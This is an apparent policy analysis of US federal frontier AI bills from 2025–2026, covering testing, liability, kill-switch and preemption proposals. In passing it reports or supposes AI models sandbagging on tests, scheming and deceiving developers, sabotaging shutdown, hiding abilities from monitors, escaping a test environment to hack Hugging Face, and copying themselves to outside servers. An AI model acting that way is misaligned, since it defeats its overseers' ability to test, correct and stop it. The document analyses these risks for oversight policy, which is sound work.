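The first was that the group had made mistakes. It hired too quickly, put some people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise. Its staff disagreed about how to pursue its mission, and two members of the founding team left early. A funder could reasonably have taken this as a warning. The former employee at first mostly blamed funders, but gave the group's own failings more weight after talking to people who knew how the funding decisions worked.

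The second explanation was that funders preferred research. The former employee roughly estimated that direct advocacy received about $20 million of the $800 million spent on AI safety each year, or 2.5%. Many grants are private, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 15%. Green-Lowe estimated that AI governance had three researchers for every advocate. Funders also worried that a clumsy advocate could turn AI safety into a partisan issue or take up congressional staff time that might have gone to a better advocate.

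Funders' general preference for research can't fully explain why this group closed while others survived, because Americans for Responsible Innovation and Encode also lobby and both received large grants. Both groups work on a wider range of AI problems and ask for less drastic laws, so funders may have objected to this group's ambition as well as its management. This is a guess, but it fits the former employee's complaint that nobody else was developing strong safety legislation at the time.

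The group that closed had been the main backer of federal licensing among the safety groups, and no other group has publicly taken over its model bill. ControlAI has outlined a licensing proposal but focuses on a ban. Schiff's MONITOR Act has since brought the idea of pre-release approval back to Congress.

The timing was also bad for the group's smaller requests, because it was no longer there to argue for its additions to the defence bill when Scalise and Sacks tried to use that bill to pass preemption.

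### Was 2025 a success?

Thierer, whose side had lost, called the July vote "a major turning point in U.S. technology policy", and Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* agreed. The best evidence of the safety groups' success is that California passed its frontier AI law within months, and New York and Illinois followed. The House version of the moratorium would have barred all three states from enforcing such a law before 2035 unless it carried a criminal penalty. Cruz's version might have restricted the states less, depending on which reading of the broadband clause was right.

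But the groups were defending other people's laws, and Congress enacted none of their own proposals on frontier AI in 2025. Even the whistleblower bill stayed in committee. The July vote did not commit any senator to support testing, audits or safety plans. Blackburn wanted to protect children and musicians, and many of the governors wanted to protect their own authority.

Some of these Republicans were open to a federal law. Angela Paxton, a Texas state senator who had urged Cruz to drop the moratorium, told the Associated Press that she wanted limited federal rules on national security and interstate commerce, with states free to handle the rest. Carson was willing to bargain over state laws, and had said in June that there was room to debate overriding "a targeted set of state AI laws" if Congress also passed a federal framework. Because the state laws survived, companies that wanted a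 single national standard still had a reason to accept federal duties in exchange for one.

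## Testing, liability and shutdown bills of 2025 and 2026

On 29 September 2025, three months after the Senate struck out the moratorium on state AI laws, Josh Hawley backed two bills that would create federal duties for AI companies. One, which he sponsored with Richard Blumenthal, would require frontier developers to take part in government testing. The other, which he co-sponsored with Dick Durbin as lead sponsor, would let people sue AI companies under product liability law. In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill on shutting down AI models. Members could support any of these bills without accepting a whole regulatory system. Safety groups have endorsed and criticised the bills, but it is unclear whether they helped to draft them.

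### The Risk Evaluation Act

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would cover systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in Romney's 2024 bill. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it. The threshold would therefore be slow to change as algorithms improved.

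The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up a testing programme to collect data on how likely each system was to cause an "adverse AI incident". The term covers loss of control, use as a weapon by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming behavior", in which a system deceives its designers or operators, for example by hiding what it can do. Romney's bill had limited its evaluation to weapons and hacking, so this bill comes much closer to what safety groups worry about.

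Some of the definitions are very loose. A system that "operates beyond the scope intended" counts as out of control, which would include a bank's chatbot that gives cooking advice. Adverse incidents also include a significant erosion of "healthy labor markets", which testers could hardly measure by examining one model. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) noted that Hawley promoted the bill partly to protect American jobs.

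Developers would have to take part in the programme and, on request, hand over any material it needed, which could include the system's code, training data and weights. Nobody could release a covered system, even as open source, without meeting both requirements. The fine for a violation would be at least $1 million a day, with no maximum.

Suppose a company plans to sell a model it trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The department asks for the weights and a description of the training data, and the company sends them. Testers with security clearances try to get past the model's safeguards, using methods at least as good as those they expect real attackers to use. They find that the model performs worse on purpose when it detects a test. They send the company a formal report on this risk, and the department works out ways to contain it.

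The company can then release the model anyway, because the bill sets no pass mark and does not let the department refuse a release over a bad result. If the company had withheld the weights, it could not have released the model and would have faced the daily fine. If it had used the model only internally, no release conditions would have applied, because the bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company.

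The test results would mainly inform Congress. Within 360 days after the bill became law, the Secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight, including standards, certification and licensing requirements. The Secretary would also propose ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing, and advise whether the government needed a new agency. The department would update these recommendations every year until the programme ended, after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Hawley and Blumenthal had proposed licensing outright in their 2023 framework, but under this bill the department would gather evidence first.

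The first plan might not contain much evidence. If the department took the full 90 days to set up the programme, it would have only nine months to test models and write its recommendations. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a blog post, noted that the bill provided no new money. Romney's bill had authorised $50 million.

### Support for the testing bill, and the fear of a veto

Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called the bill "a serious attempt" at transparency and accountability in a statement MacKenzie published in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*. A MIRI researcher was more enthusiastic in the institute's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), and especially liked that the bill took superintelligence seriously. The bill would require the department to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, "including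 potential nationalization".

The MIRI researcher regretted that companies would not have to disclose anything before training a model or using it internally, and that the plan for permanent oversight did not have to cover superintelligence built in other countries. The first criticism is mostly right. But a company becomes a covered developer when it takes steps to start a training run, and its duty to hand over material does not depend on a release, so the Secretary could ask for material early. The company would not have to announce the run, though, so the Secretary would have to learn of it some other way.

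Dean Ball, who wrote the 2025 transparency draft, called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI", according to Reason. Supporters can answer that the department would have no power to reject a model. But the bill does not define what taking part involves and sets no deadline for the department to finish, so a Secretary who wanted to delay a release could keep asking for more material. Romney's bill would have let officials prohibit a release, but it limited their review to 90 days. A similar deadline here would answer most of Ball's objection.

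Every copy of the weights the department held would also be one more that foreign spies could try to steal, though the department has long experience guarding nuclear secrets.

### Mandatory testing and CAISI

The government already tests some frontier models without this law. It does so through CAISI's agreements with developers and through a voluntary pre-release review under Executive Order 14409, which Sen. Mark Warner's office described. Hawley said in September 2026 that he was glad the administration was doing some of this "informally" but wanted "a little more process around it", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

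His bill would stop companies from opting out, guarantee Congress an annual report, and keep the programme going if a future president lost interest. In February 2026, senators from both parties reintroduced a bill that would give CAISI a basis in law (Sen. Hickenlooper's office, 2026). If Congress passed both bills, two departments would test the same models, and Congress would have to divide the work between them.

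The voluntary system is also hard for outsiders to follow. Democratic senators complained about this in August and asked for the system's "public process and standards" in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Sen. Gillibrand's office. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led a similar request from outside groups, and the non-profit Protect Democracy sued to obtain the review framework, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would only partly make testing more open, because its tests would be classified and the department would not have to publish its plan.

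The informal system has been stricter than the bill in one way. OpenAI waited for the administration's approval before releasing GPT-5.6 broadly, whereas the bill would let a company that had cooperated fully release its model whatever the testers thought.

### The September letter

The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, which Ted Cruz chairs. In June 2026, LegisLetter's *S. 2938* still listed that referral as the latest action. Senator Marsha Blackburn had included both this bill and Durbin's in a much larger draft in March, according to Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation attacked the draft in *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026), partly for telling the Energy Department to study nationalisation.

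Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on the original bill in their September 2026 letter. They wrote that the recent hacks by AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger to the country's networks, Solender reported. A vote on the Senate floor would have bypassed Cruz's committee. But John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, said that week that he did not see any AI measure ready for a vote, according to Roll Call.

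The hacks were a better argument for federal rules in general than for this bill. The bill would not require companies to report incidents, and its condition on releasing models would not address a dangerous model that a company was still testing. It had not become law by early December.

### The AI LEAD Act

Durbin's bill would treat AI systems as products, so that people could sue over a defective model much as they can over a defective car. Its definition of an AI system has no compute threshold and covers almost any software that helps make predictions, recommendations or decisions.

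The US Congress' *AI LEAD Act* (2025) would let the US Attorney General, state attorneys general, individuals and groups of individuals sue in federal court. The bill does not list companies, although its headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer". A company whose servers an AI system had broken into might first have to argue that it has the right to sue.

A developer could be liable on any of four grounds:

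- It was careless in designing the system, which includes choosing the training data and testing the result. The claimant would usually have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk.
- It failed to warn users adequately about a risk it knew of or should have foreseen.
- The system did not live up to an explicit promise.
- The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous, even if the user misused it in a way the developer could have foreseen. Liability here is strict, whatever care the developer took.

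The bill is easier on deployers, the people and businesses that use a system or offer it to others. They would be liable as developers if they substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. Otherwise, a court would have to dismiss the case against them on request, as long as the developer was in court and able to pay. If the developer was bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the deployer could be liable in its place, so a hospital that bought software from a failed start-up could owe damages for the start-up's mistakes.

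### What the liability bill would add after a catastrophe

If a terrorist uses an AI model to make a virus that kills thousands of people, the victims' families can already sue the developer for negligence under state law. But they may have to argue about whether a model is a product and whether the developer is responsible for another person's crime. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* calls the future of such claims uncertain.

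The bill would settle the question about products and help with the one about responsibility. Its definition of "design" includes "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a dangerous ability would count as part of the product even if the developer had not planned it. Strict liability would also extend to foreseeable misuse. If a company's own tests had shown that its model could help make a virus, the company could hardly claim that the danger was unforeseen.

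The bill excuses a developer from strict liability for harm caused solely by a substantial modification, but only if the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated the change. Developers of open models might find it hard to blame whoever removed the safeguards, because they know that people routinely retrain these models.

The families would still have to prove that the model caused the deaths, which would be difficult if the terrorist had also used textbooks and other models. Even if they won, they could recover only what the company had. Ten thousand deaths at $5 million each would come to $50 billion, and the bill does not require developers to carry insurance. The bill also makes a developer and deployer who are both at fault "jointly and severally liable", but then contradicts this by limiting each to its own share of the damages.

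Nobody could use the bill to stop a dangerous model before it hurt someone, because all four grounds on which the Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction require that harm has already occurred. For catastrophic risks, the bill would work mainly by making companies afraid of being sued, but that fear adds little deterrence once the damage is large enough to bankrupt them.

Durbin mostly talked about children and chatbots when he argued for the bill. Its supporters include the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, and the Social Media Victims Law Center, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*. Both would have more cases to bring if the bill passed, though they may still be right that it is needed.

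The bill's retroactivity is its hardest part to defend. It would apply to any lawsuit filed after it became law, even over earlier harm. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* warned that this could be unfair and raise constitutional problems. A company cannot redesign a model it already sold in 2023. Supporters could argue that retroactive liability for carelessness is fair because state law already required companies to take care, but that argument does not cover strict liability, which would apply to careful companies too. Congress could solve this by limiting strict liability to products sold after the law took effect.

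Senators Peter Welch and Angus King joined Durbin's bill as co-sponsors in March 2026, but it had received no roll-call vote by August, according to PolicyRisk. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported that a House Democrat published a separate draft in October to make suing AI developers easier. Durbin's bill had not become law by early December. He did not run for re-election, so another senator will have to take it over in the next Congress.

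### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu and Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), H.R. 9917, on 23 July 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had recently escaped from its test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No federal law required developers to be able to shut their models down.

Lieu's published text of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would cover systems developed with more than $100 million of computing at current American cloud prices. At $2 per chip-hour, that would buy about 7 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly less than the threshold in the testing bill. As computing gets cheaper, a model would need more operations to qualify. A company would be covered only if it offered such a system through a hosted service or something similar and had earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of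 Homeland Security would have to update these definitions every year and would not need Congress's approval.

Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off particular users and shut the model down completely. The department would also consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities or switching customers to an earlier version. These milder measures could be very important if a power company or hospital depended on the model. The bill would require a "technical capability" but would not require a person to operate it, although news reports described the switch as human-operated.

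Companies would report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning about it. The Secretary of Homeland Security could then order the company to act, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. An incident would qualify if a model did any of the following:

- sabotaged an instruction to shut it down;
- hid an ability or action from a monitoring or shutdown system;
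- pursued a goal that its developer or operator had not intended;
- unintentionally caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.

Most of these events require no actual damage, so the Secretary could intervene before a disaster, but only after one of them had happened. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would let the Secretary of Commerce act on an imminent risk.

The bill might not have covered the attack that prompted it. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) reported that the attack happened during internal testing. The department could argue that the test ended when the model got out, but OpenAI could reply that the incident began as a test. The exclusion makes sense for a model that misbehaves inside a sealed environment, because developers should be free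 to provoke bad behaviour there. Congress could keep the exclusion for those cases and remove it for any model that reaches an outside system.

### Shutting down a model with many copies

A model is essentially a large file of weights, which a company loads onto many servers. If the company controls all the servers that hold copies, it can shut the model down by stopping them from running it. Agents that rely on the model would also stop, because they have to contact the servers for each decision. But any malicious programs they had already installed on other computers could keep running.

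The company would also have to preserve the model's weights and records of its actions so that investigators could study the incident. A shutdown order would therefore suspend the model without destroying it.

A company cannot shut down a model once its weights are on other people's machines. The company could have published the weights, a thief could have stolen them, or the model might have copied itself. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute said that advanced models had tried to copy themselves to outside servers in controlled tests, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office. The developer could close its own service, but that would not stop the other copies. A switch built into the accompanying software would be little help, because anyone with the weights could run them with different software.

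Someone would then have to find every copy and persuade or force the owner of each machine to turn it off. Cloud providers could help with copies on their servers, but copies abroad would require help from other governments, and private copies could be impossible to find. The bill does not address this. Its orders bind only the covered company, and a developer that publishes weights without running a hosted service may not be covered. The department would, however, have to consider how companies distribute their weights when it updated the definitions.

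Lieu is mainly concerned about closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. He said in August that "advanced closed-weight models" were already hacking other companies (Rep. Lieu's office, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). A shutdown power is useful against those models as long as nobody has stolen their weights. The government would have to act on open models before their release, which this bill does not allow.

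### Endorsements and the power to give orders

The AI Policy Network, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ControlAI and the Alliance for Secure AI all endorsed the shutdown bill, as did Chaudhry. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argued that customers would trust American AI more if developers could stop it. Connor Leahy of ControlAI called the bill a great step but said that more work was needed on the risk of extinction. ControlAI's main request is still a ban on superintelligence, but its endorsement shows that it will also support much smaller measures.

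ControlAI also wrote the material for 5 Calls' *Support the AI Kill Switch Act*, a page that helps people phone their representatives. According to the page, the bill would require testing before deployment, but the text Lieu published contains no such requirement.

Critics of government power have more reason to worry about this bill than about the testing bill. A single department could cut off a service that millions of people use. Because the bill defines loss of control so broadly, an administration that disliked a company might use a minor incident as an excuse to do this. Fines for disobeying an order could reach $20 million a day. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court.

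As safeguards, the bill would require an order to be proportionate to the incident and the Secretary to explain it to Congress. The sponsors argue that the government already shuts down models without a law designed for the purpose. According to Rep. Lieu's office, the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A clear procedure with a right of appeal would be better, but the bill would not repeal the export law, so an administration could still choose whichever power gave the company less protection.

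Lieu wanted Congress to pass the bill in 2026. It had not become law by early December and, like the testing and liability bills, will expire in January.

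## Spring and summer 2026: the Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an unprecedented ability to hack. Until then the Trump administration had mostly dismissed worries about AI and national security, and its main response had been to try to override state safety laws. After the announcement, senior officials began to talk about balancing innovation with safety, and even considered requiring developers to get approval before releasing a frontier model, as drug companies must for new drugs. Charlie Bullock, who studies catastrophic risks from AI at the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, called the shift remarkable in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026).

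In early June, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release. The National Security Agency, which runs American electronic espionage, would lead the review and test how well models could attack computer systems.

Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on 4 June. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws and had spent months looking for a Democrat who would back some form of preemption. Trahan had long wanted more oversight of AI, and wrote that she supported the bill because of Mythos. DLA Piper noted that the two argued in a joint article that AI policy would last only if both parties wrote it. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats joined them.

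Eight days after the release, the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from everyone. Bullock took no position on whether the danger justified the restriction, but he objected that the government had improvised, using legal powers not designed for AI and giving the company no due process. The White House had gone from voluntary review to something close to licensing in under two weeks, without a new law.

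### What the June draft required

The first part of the draft set rules for frontier developers, while other parts covered subjects such as school lessons on AI and liquid cooling for data centres. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defined a frontier developer as a company that had trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had more than $50 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A developer with more than $500 million in revenue was a "large" frontier developer and had heavier duties. The revenue threshold would have exempted a laboratory that had raised billions of dollars but sold almost nothing, however dangerous its model.

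The main duties were these:

- Every frontier developer would publish a report when it released a new or substantially changed model. The report would cover the model's intended uses, any restrictions, and the results of the developer's tests for catastrophic risk.
- Every frontier developer would report a critical safety incident to CAISI within 15 days of discovering it. Incidents included stolen model weights, loss of control and the failure of a model's safeguards.
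- Large developers would publish a safety plan and follow it. The plan would explain which capabilities the company considered dangerous, how it tested for them, and how it decided whether to release a model or use it internally.
- Large developers would hire an auditor licensed by CAISI, which would report every six months.

A developer that broke these rules could pay up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting separately. A large developer that published its plan 30 days late, for example, could pay up to $30 million. That is 6% of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million but 0.06% for one that earns $50 billion, so the fines would have mattered least to the biggest companies. State attorneys general could also sue to enforce the rules.

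The auditors would check whether a developer had followed its safety plan and whether the plan was good enough. A plan would be good enough if it made a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. A model with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage has an expected cost of $10 billion, so it would pass if the auditor expected it to bring $20 billion in benefits. It would pass even though the public would bear most of the risk while the company collected much of the benefit.

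Auditors would also have struggled to measure the risk. In its comments on a separate policy proposal, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that experts have no agreed way to evaluate loss of control, or even a model's ability to help with cyberattacks and weapons. It also warned that vague terms can stay vague for a long time. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later the government still had no settled definition of a "critical" incident.

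The draft's main incentive for auditors to be careful was the threat of losing their licence. CAISI would have to revoke an auditor's licence if models the auditor had approved turned out to lack adequate safeguards. Victims of a disaster could hardly ever sue the auditor, because they would have to prove wilful misconduct.

CAISI would have needed many more staff. The draft authorised $100 million a year for three years, compared with a current budget of $15 million, and let the centre pay technical experts above the normal government scale. But CAISI's new legal basis and the requirements for safety plans and audits would all expire three years after the bill became law, unless Congress renewed them. Developers would have up to a year to publish their first plan and hire an auditor, so the full system would run for only about two years. The expiry date might also have discouraged skilled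 people from joining CAISI.

### Which state laws the draft would override

For the same three years, states could not pass or enforce any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, listed five laws that this restriction would affect. Bullock thought the list was too short.

| State law | What it covers | Would the draft override it? |
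|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Safety plans and incident reports from frontier developers, plus outside audits in Illinois | Yes, though the sponsors called this "federalizing" the laws |
| California AB 2013 | Public summaries of a model's training data | Yes, as the sponsors and Bullock agreed |
| California SB 942 | Watermarks on AI-generated images, audio and video | In part, by the sponsors' account |
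| Texas TRAIGA | Among other things, a ban on developing AI in order to produce child sexual abuse material | Almost certainly, in Bullock's view |
| Colorado SB 189 | A lighter replacement for the state's law on algorithmic bias | Almost certainly, in Bullock's view |
| Some California privacy regulations | Automated decision-making | Almost certainly, in Bullock's view |
| Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act and similar laws | Children's safety with chatbots | Unclear |

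The sponsors distinguished between laws they would "federalize" and laws they would preempt, but Roll Call noted that the bill did not. Either way, a state could no longer enforce its own law, but its attorney general could enforce the federal version.

The draft left in place state laws on how people use or offer AI products, general laws such as those on civil rights and privacy, and the right to sue under common law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explained that this made the draft much narrower than the 2025 moratorium. The group also warned that many state laws don't separate development from use. For example, a chatbot law might apply only to companies that offer chatbots to the public, but require a change that they can make only by retraining the model.

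The timing was also a problem because the override would have started as soon as the bill became law, while large developers would have had up to a year to publish a federal safety plan. During that year, a developer in California could have taken down its state-required plan without breaking any federal rule.

### Safety groups and the price of a federal law

The draft split supporters of regulation. Days before its release, Americans for Responsible Innovation started an advertising campaign in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state. Brad Carson called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the existing minimum standard into a maximum. The group's *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws* (2026) warned that the draft would freeze laws protecting children, workers and consumers. Carson had said a year earlier that he was open to overriding a targeted set of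 state laws in return for a federal framework, but he would not accept the terms on which the draft offered that kind of exchange.

The Alliance for Secure AI was somewhat friendlier to the draft. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, praised it for being bipartisan and for taking catastrophic risk and loss of control seriously. But he told Roll Call that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI to justify stopping states from acting. He argued that a national standard should protect at least as much as it preempts.

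More than 130 civil-society groups asked congressional leaders to reject the draft. A commission on AI set up by House Democrats said the draft did "not meet the enormity of the moment". Bullock thought this was a little unfair, because hardly any other bill was nearly as ambitious. He called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet published, but concluded that it would do more harm than good as written.

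He started from the possibility that AI would have very serious consequences for national security within ten years, and perhaps within two. If so, the country would probably need strict regulation, and only the federal government has the expertise, money and constitutional authority to carry it out. A government can't build that expertise in a few months, so he argued that Congress should start early, even with modest rules.

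He then argued that state laws could not do the same job. Illinois requires audits, but its law requires little of auditors beyond competence and following accepted standards. AI companies choose and pay their auditors, so auditors will compete to be the least demanding. Under the draft, CAISI could have written detailed rules against conflicts of interest and revoked auditors' licences. California requires safety plans, but xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, complies with a short and very general one. The draft would have let the Commerce Department set a minimum standard for these plans.

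This part of Bullock's case depends on officials who want to use these powers. He conceded that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had generally been sceptical about AI safety, but still thought it useful to have the powers in law in case a future crisis changed an administration's mind.

His objection to preemption began with the phrase "specifically regulating", which no existing preemption law uses. He expected courts to consider what a state law does as well as how it is worded. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, a case about federal control of slaughterhouses, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork. The ban was written as a rule for shops, but in practice it regulated slaughterhouses. Similarly, a state rule about selling chatbots could count as a rule about training them if a company could comply only by changing how it trained them.

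He was more concerned about future laws than existing ones. He expected AI to become more dangerous over the next three years, and states to respond with laws that were politically impossible in 2026. The draft would have blocked many of these laws in advance. Since states had found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws, he feared that the country would be stuck with the rules of 2026.

Bullock feared that the 2026 rules would last indefinitely. The sponsors partly addressed this by having the override end after three years, which Rep. Lori Trahan's office said would force Congress to return to the subject. Three years is still a long time in AI, though, and the federal duties would end on the same day as the override. If Congress failed to agree on a new law by then, states would get their powers back and the federal audits would stop.

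Bullock proposed a simpler exchange, in which Congress would override state laws only on subjects where it had replaced them with a strong federal rule. He predicted that most of the AI safety community and many child-safety advocates would then support the bill or at least stop opposing it. He also criticised people who rejected the draft outright, arguing that without a law the government would handle each dangerous model as it had handled Fable 5.

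### What industry wanted

Although the draft contained preemption, NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, objected to it over trade secrets. Developers could remove these from anything they published, and the public could not obtain audit reports through freedom of information requests. But auditors would see everything, and state attorneys general could request the non-public information too, which would make a leak more likely. Congress could reduce this risk by limiting how many offices received the full reports, but auditors would still need to see how a company trains and protects its models to judge whether the models are safe.

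In June, OpenAI proposed that Congress write state rules into federal law and then preempt the states. The draft already did some of this, since it copied parts of California's law almost word for word. A company that already obeyed the California rules would have little extra work and would no longer face the risk of another state passing something stricter. Safety groups would gain much less, because they would give up future state laws in return for duties that the largest developers already had. The exchange was more attractive to them in the House draft, which added licensed auditors and a regulator with the power to write rules.

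The White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) described the draft as the best chance yet for significant federal action, but reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. Many observers did not expect the draft to get out of committee, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*.

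### What changed in the FRONTIER Act

On 23 July the same six members introduced the rules for frontier developers as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). They left out the draft's provisions on jobs, education and research.

They also made the preemption much narrower. States could no longer impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as examples of the clause's targets. It adds that states could keep laws that protect minors or regulate how people use AI. The Texas, Colorado and Idaho laws and California's law on training data would probably have survived.

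This was close to the exchange that Bullock had asked for, but it did not remove his worry about future laws, because states still could not have required stricter audits of frontier models. The preemption was narrower than in the June version, which would have expired after three years, but it may have been permanent, since the summary mentions no end date.

Several other changes brought the bill closer to the state laws it would replace. In June, the Future of Privacy Forum had listed differences between the draft and those laws. New York and Illinois gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, rather than the draft's 15 days. State laws also counted a model's deception of its developer as an incident, and two of them required large developers to register their ownership details. The July bill adopted all three rules. Whoever suggested them, these changes weakened the argument that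 a federal law would lower existing standards.

The sponsors also changed the size thresholds. Any company that trained a frontier model would now be a frontier developer, whatever its revenue. To count as large, it would need more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous three years. A laboratory that earned $20 million a year and spent $2 billion on AI over that period would have been exempt under the June version, but the July version would have required it to publish a safety plan and hire an auditor every year.

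The June version required every large developer to have a licensed auditor judge whether its plan was adequate, but the July bill kept this requirement only for the very largest developers. A company that earned $1.5 billion a year and spent $8 billion on AI over three years would fall below the new thresholds, so its auditor would check only that it had followed its own plan. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, defended the tiers, saying that Congress should not regulate every developer in the same way, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). His argument is reasonable when applied to compliance costs, but a model's danger depends on what it can do, and a company with less revenue can still build a very capable model.

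The bill also let officials raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but only Congress could lower them. MIRI had warned the Senate in 2024 that the compute needed for a given capability was halving about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a model at the compute threshold two years later with one-eighth of the compute, and would have no duties under the bill.

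A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules and license the auditors, instead of CAISI's director. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan mentions no funding comparable to the $100 million a year in the June draft. Losing that funding would be a serious setback if, as Bullock argued, the main benefit of an early law is that the government starts to build expertise.

He had also complained that a developer with inadequate safeguards faced no clear consequences. The House text improved on this slightly. A very large developer would have to publish each assessment with sensitive details removed, and would have 14 days to tell its auditor what it had done, or planned to do, about any problems. The developer could reply that it planned to do nothing, and the bill set no fine for that, although the Under Secretary could write rules requiring corrective action in some cases.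 Auditors had good reason to report problems, because an auditor could keep its licence after a failure if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy.

The sponsors dropped the June draft's whistleblower section. It had protected only workers who reported a breach of federal law, so Bullock thought it added little to existing state protections. Grassley's bill, which also covers reports of dangers that break no law, remained the better option for safety groups.

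The biggest addition was an emergency power for the Secretary of Commerce, who could issue a provisional order for up to 45 days on a preliminary judgement that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A final order would need written findings and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. These orders would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on those grounds.

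If the bill had been law in June, the administration could not have used export controls against Fable 5 by citing an imminent catastrophe. It would have had to explain the danger in writing and defend its order at a hearing if Anthropic asked for one. But officials could still have used export controls without declaring an emergency or meeting these requirements if they gave another reason, such as keeping American technology from a foreign rival.

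## September to December 2026: failed Senate talks and plans for a new Congress

While the FRONTIER Act waited in House committees in September 2026, Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar and Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz were privately negotiating another frontier AI bill. Thune, the majority leader, decides what reaches the Senate floor, and Cruz's Commerce Committee would handle the bill. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that people close to the talks thought no other AI safety bill had a chance before 2027. By the end of the month the talks had stalled.

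### Three weeks of talks

The bill built on the one that Thune and Klobuchar had got through committee in 2024, aides told Roll Call. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Cruz had cancelled a markup planned for before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. IAPP reported that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September was the main motive for the bill. But AI companies and advocacy groups were already commenting on a draft two days later, so his warning probably sped up the bill more than it prompted it.

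The senators did not publish the draft. Cruz wrote on X that it would address "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", which was a change from 2024, when he had called the existential dangers of AI "all theoretical". Klobuchar promised "commonsense guardrails" and wanted to act at once. Gold reported that the bill might be ready to introduce the following week.

OpenAI also wanted Congress to act quickly. On 9 September its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called for "a bias toward meaningful action over policy perfection", and the company emailed congressional offices to ask for a law. His argument had merit, since Congress seldom focuses on one subject for long. But OpenAI also had its own reason to want speed. The draft would preempt state laws, as the company had asked Congress to do in June, and the next Congress might not.

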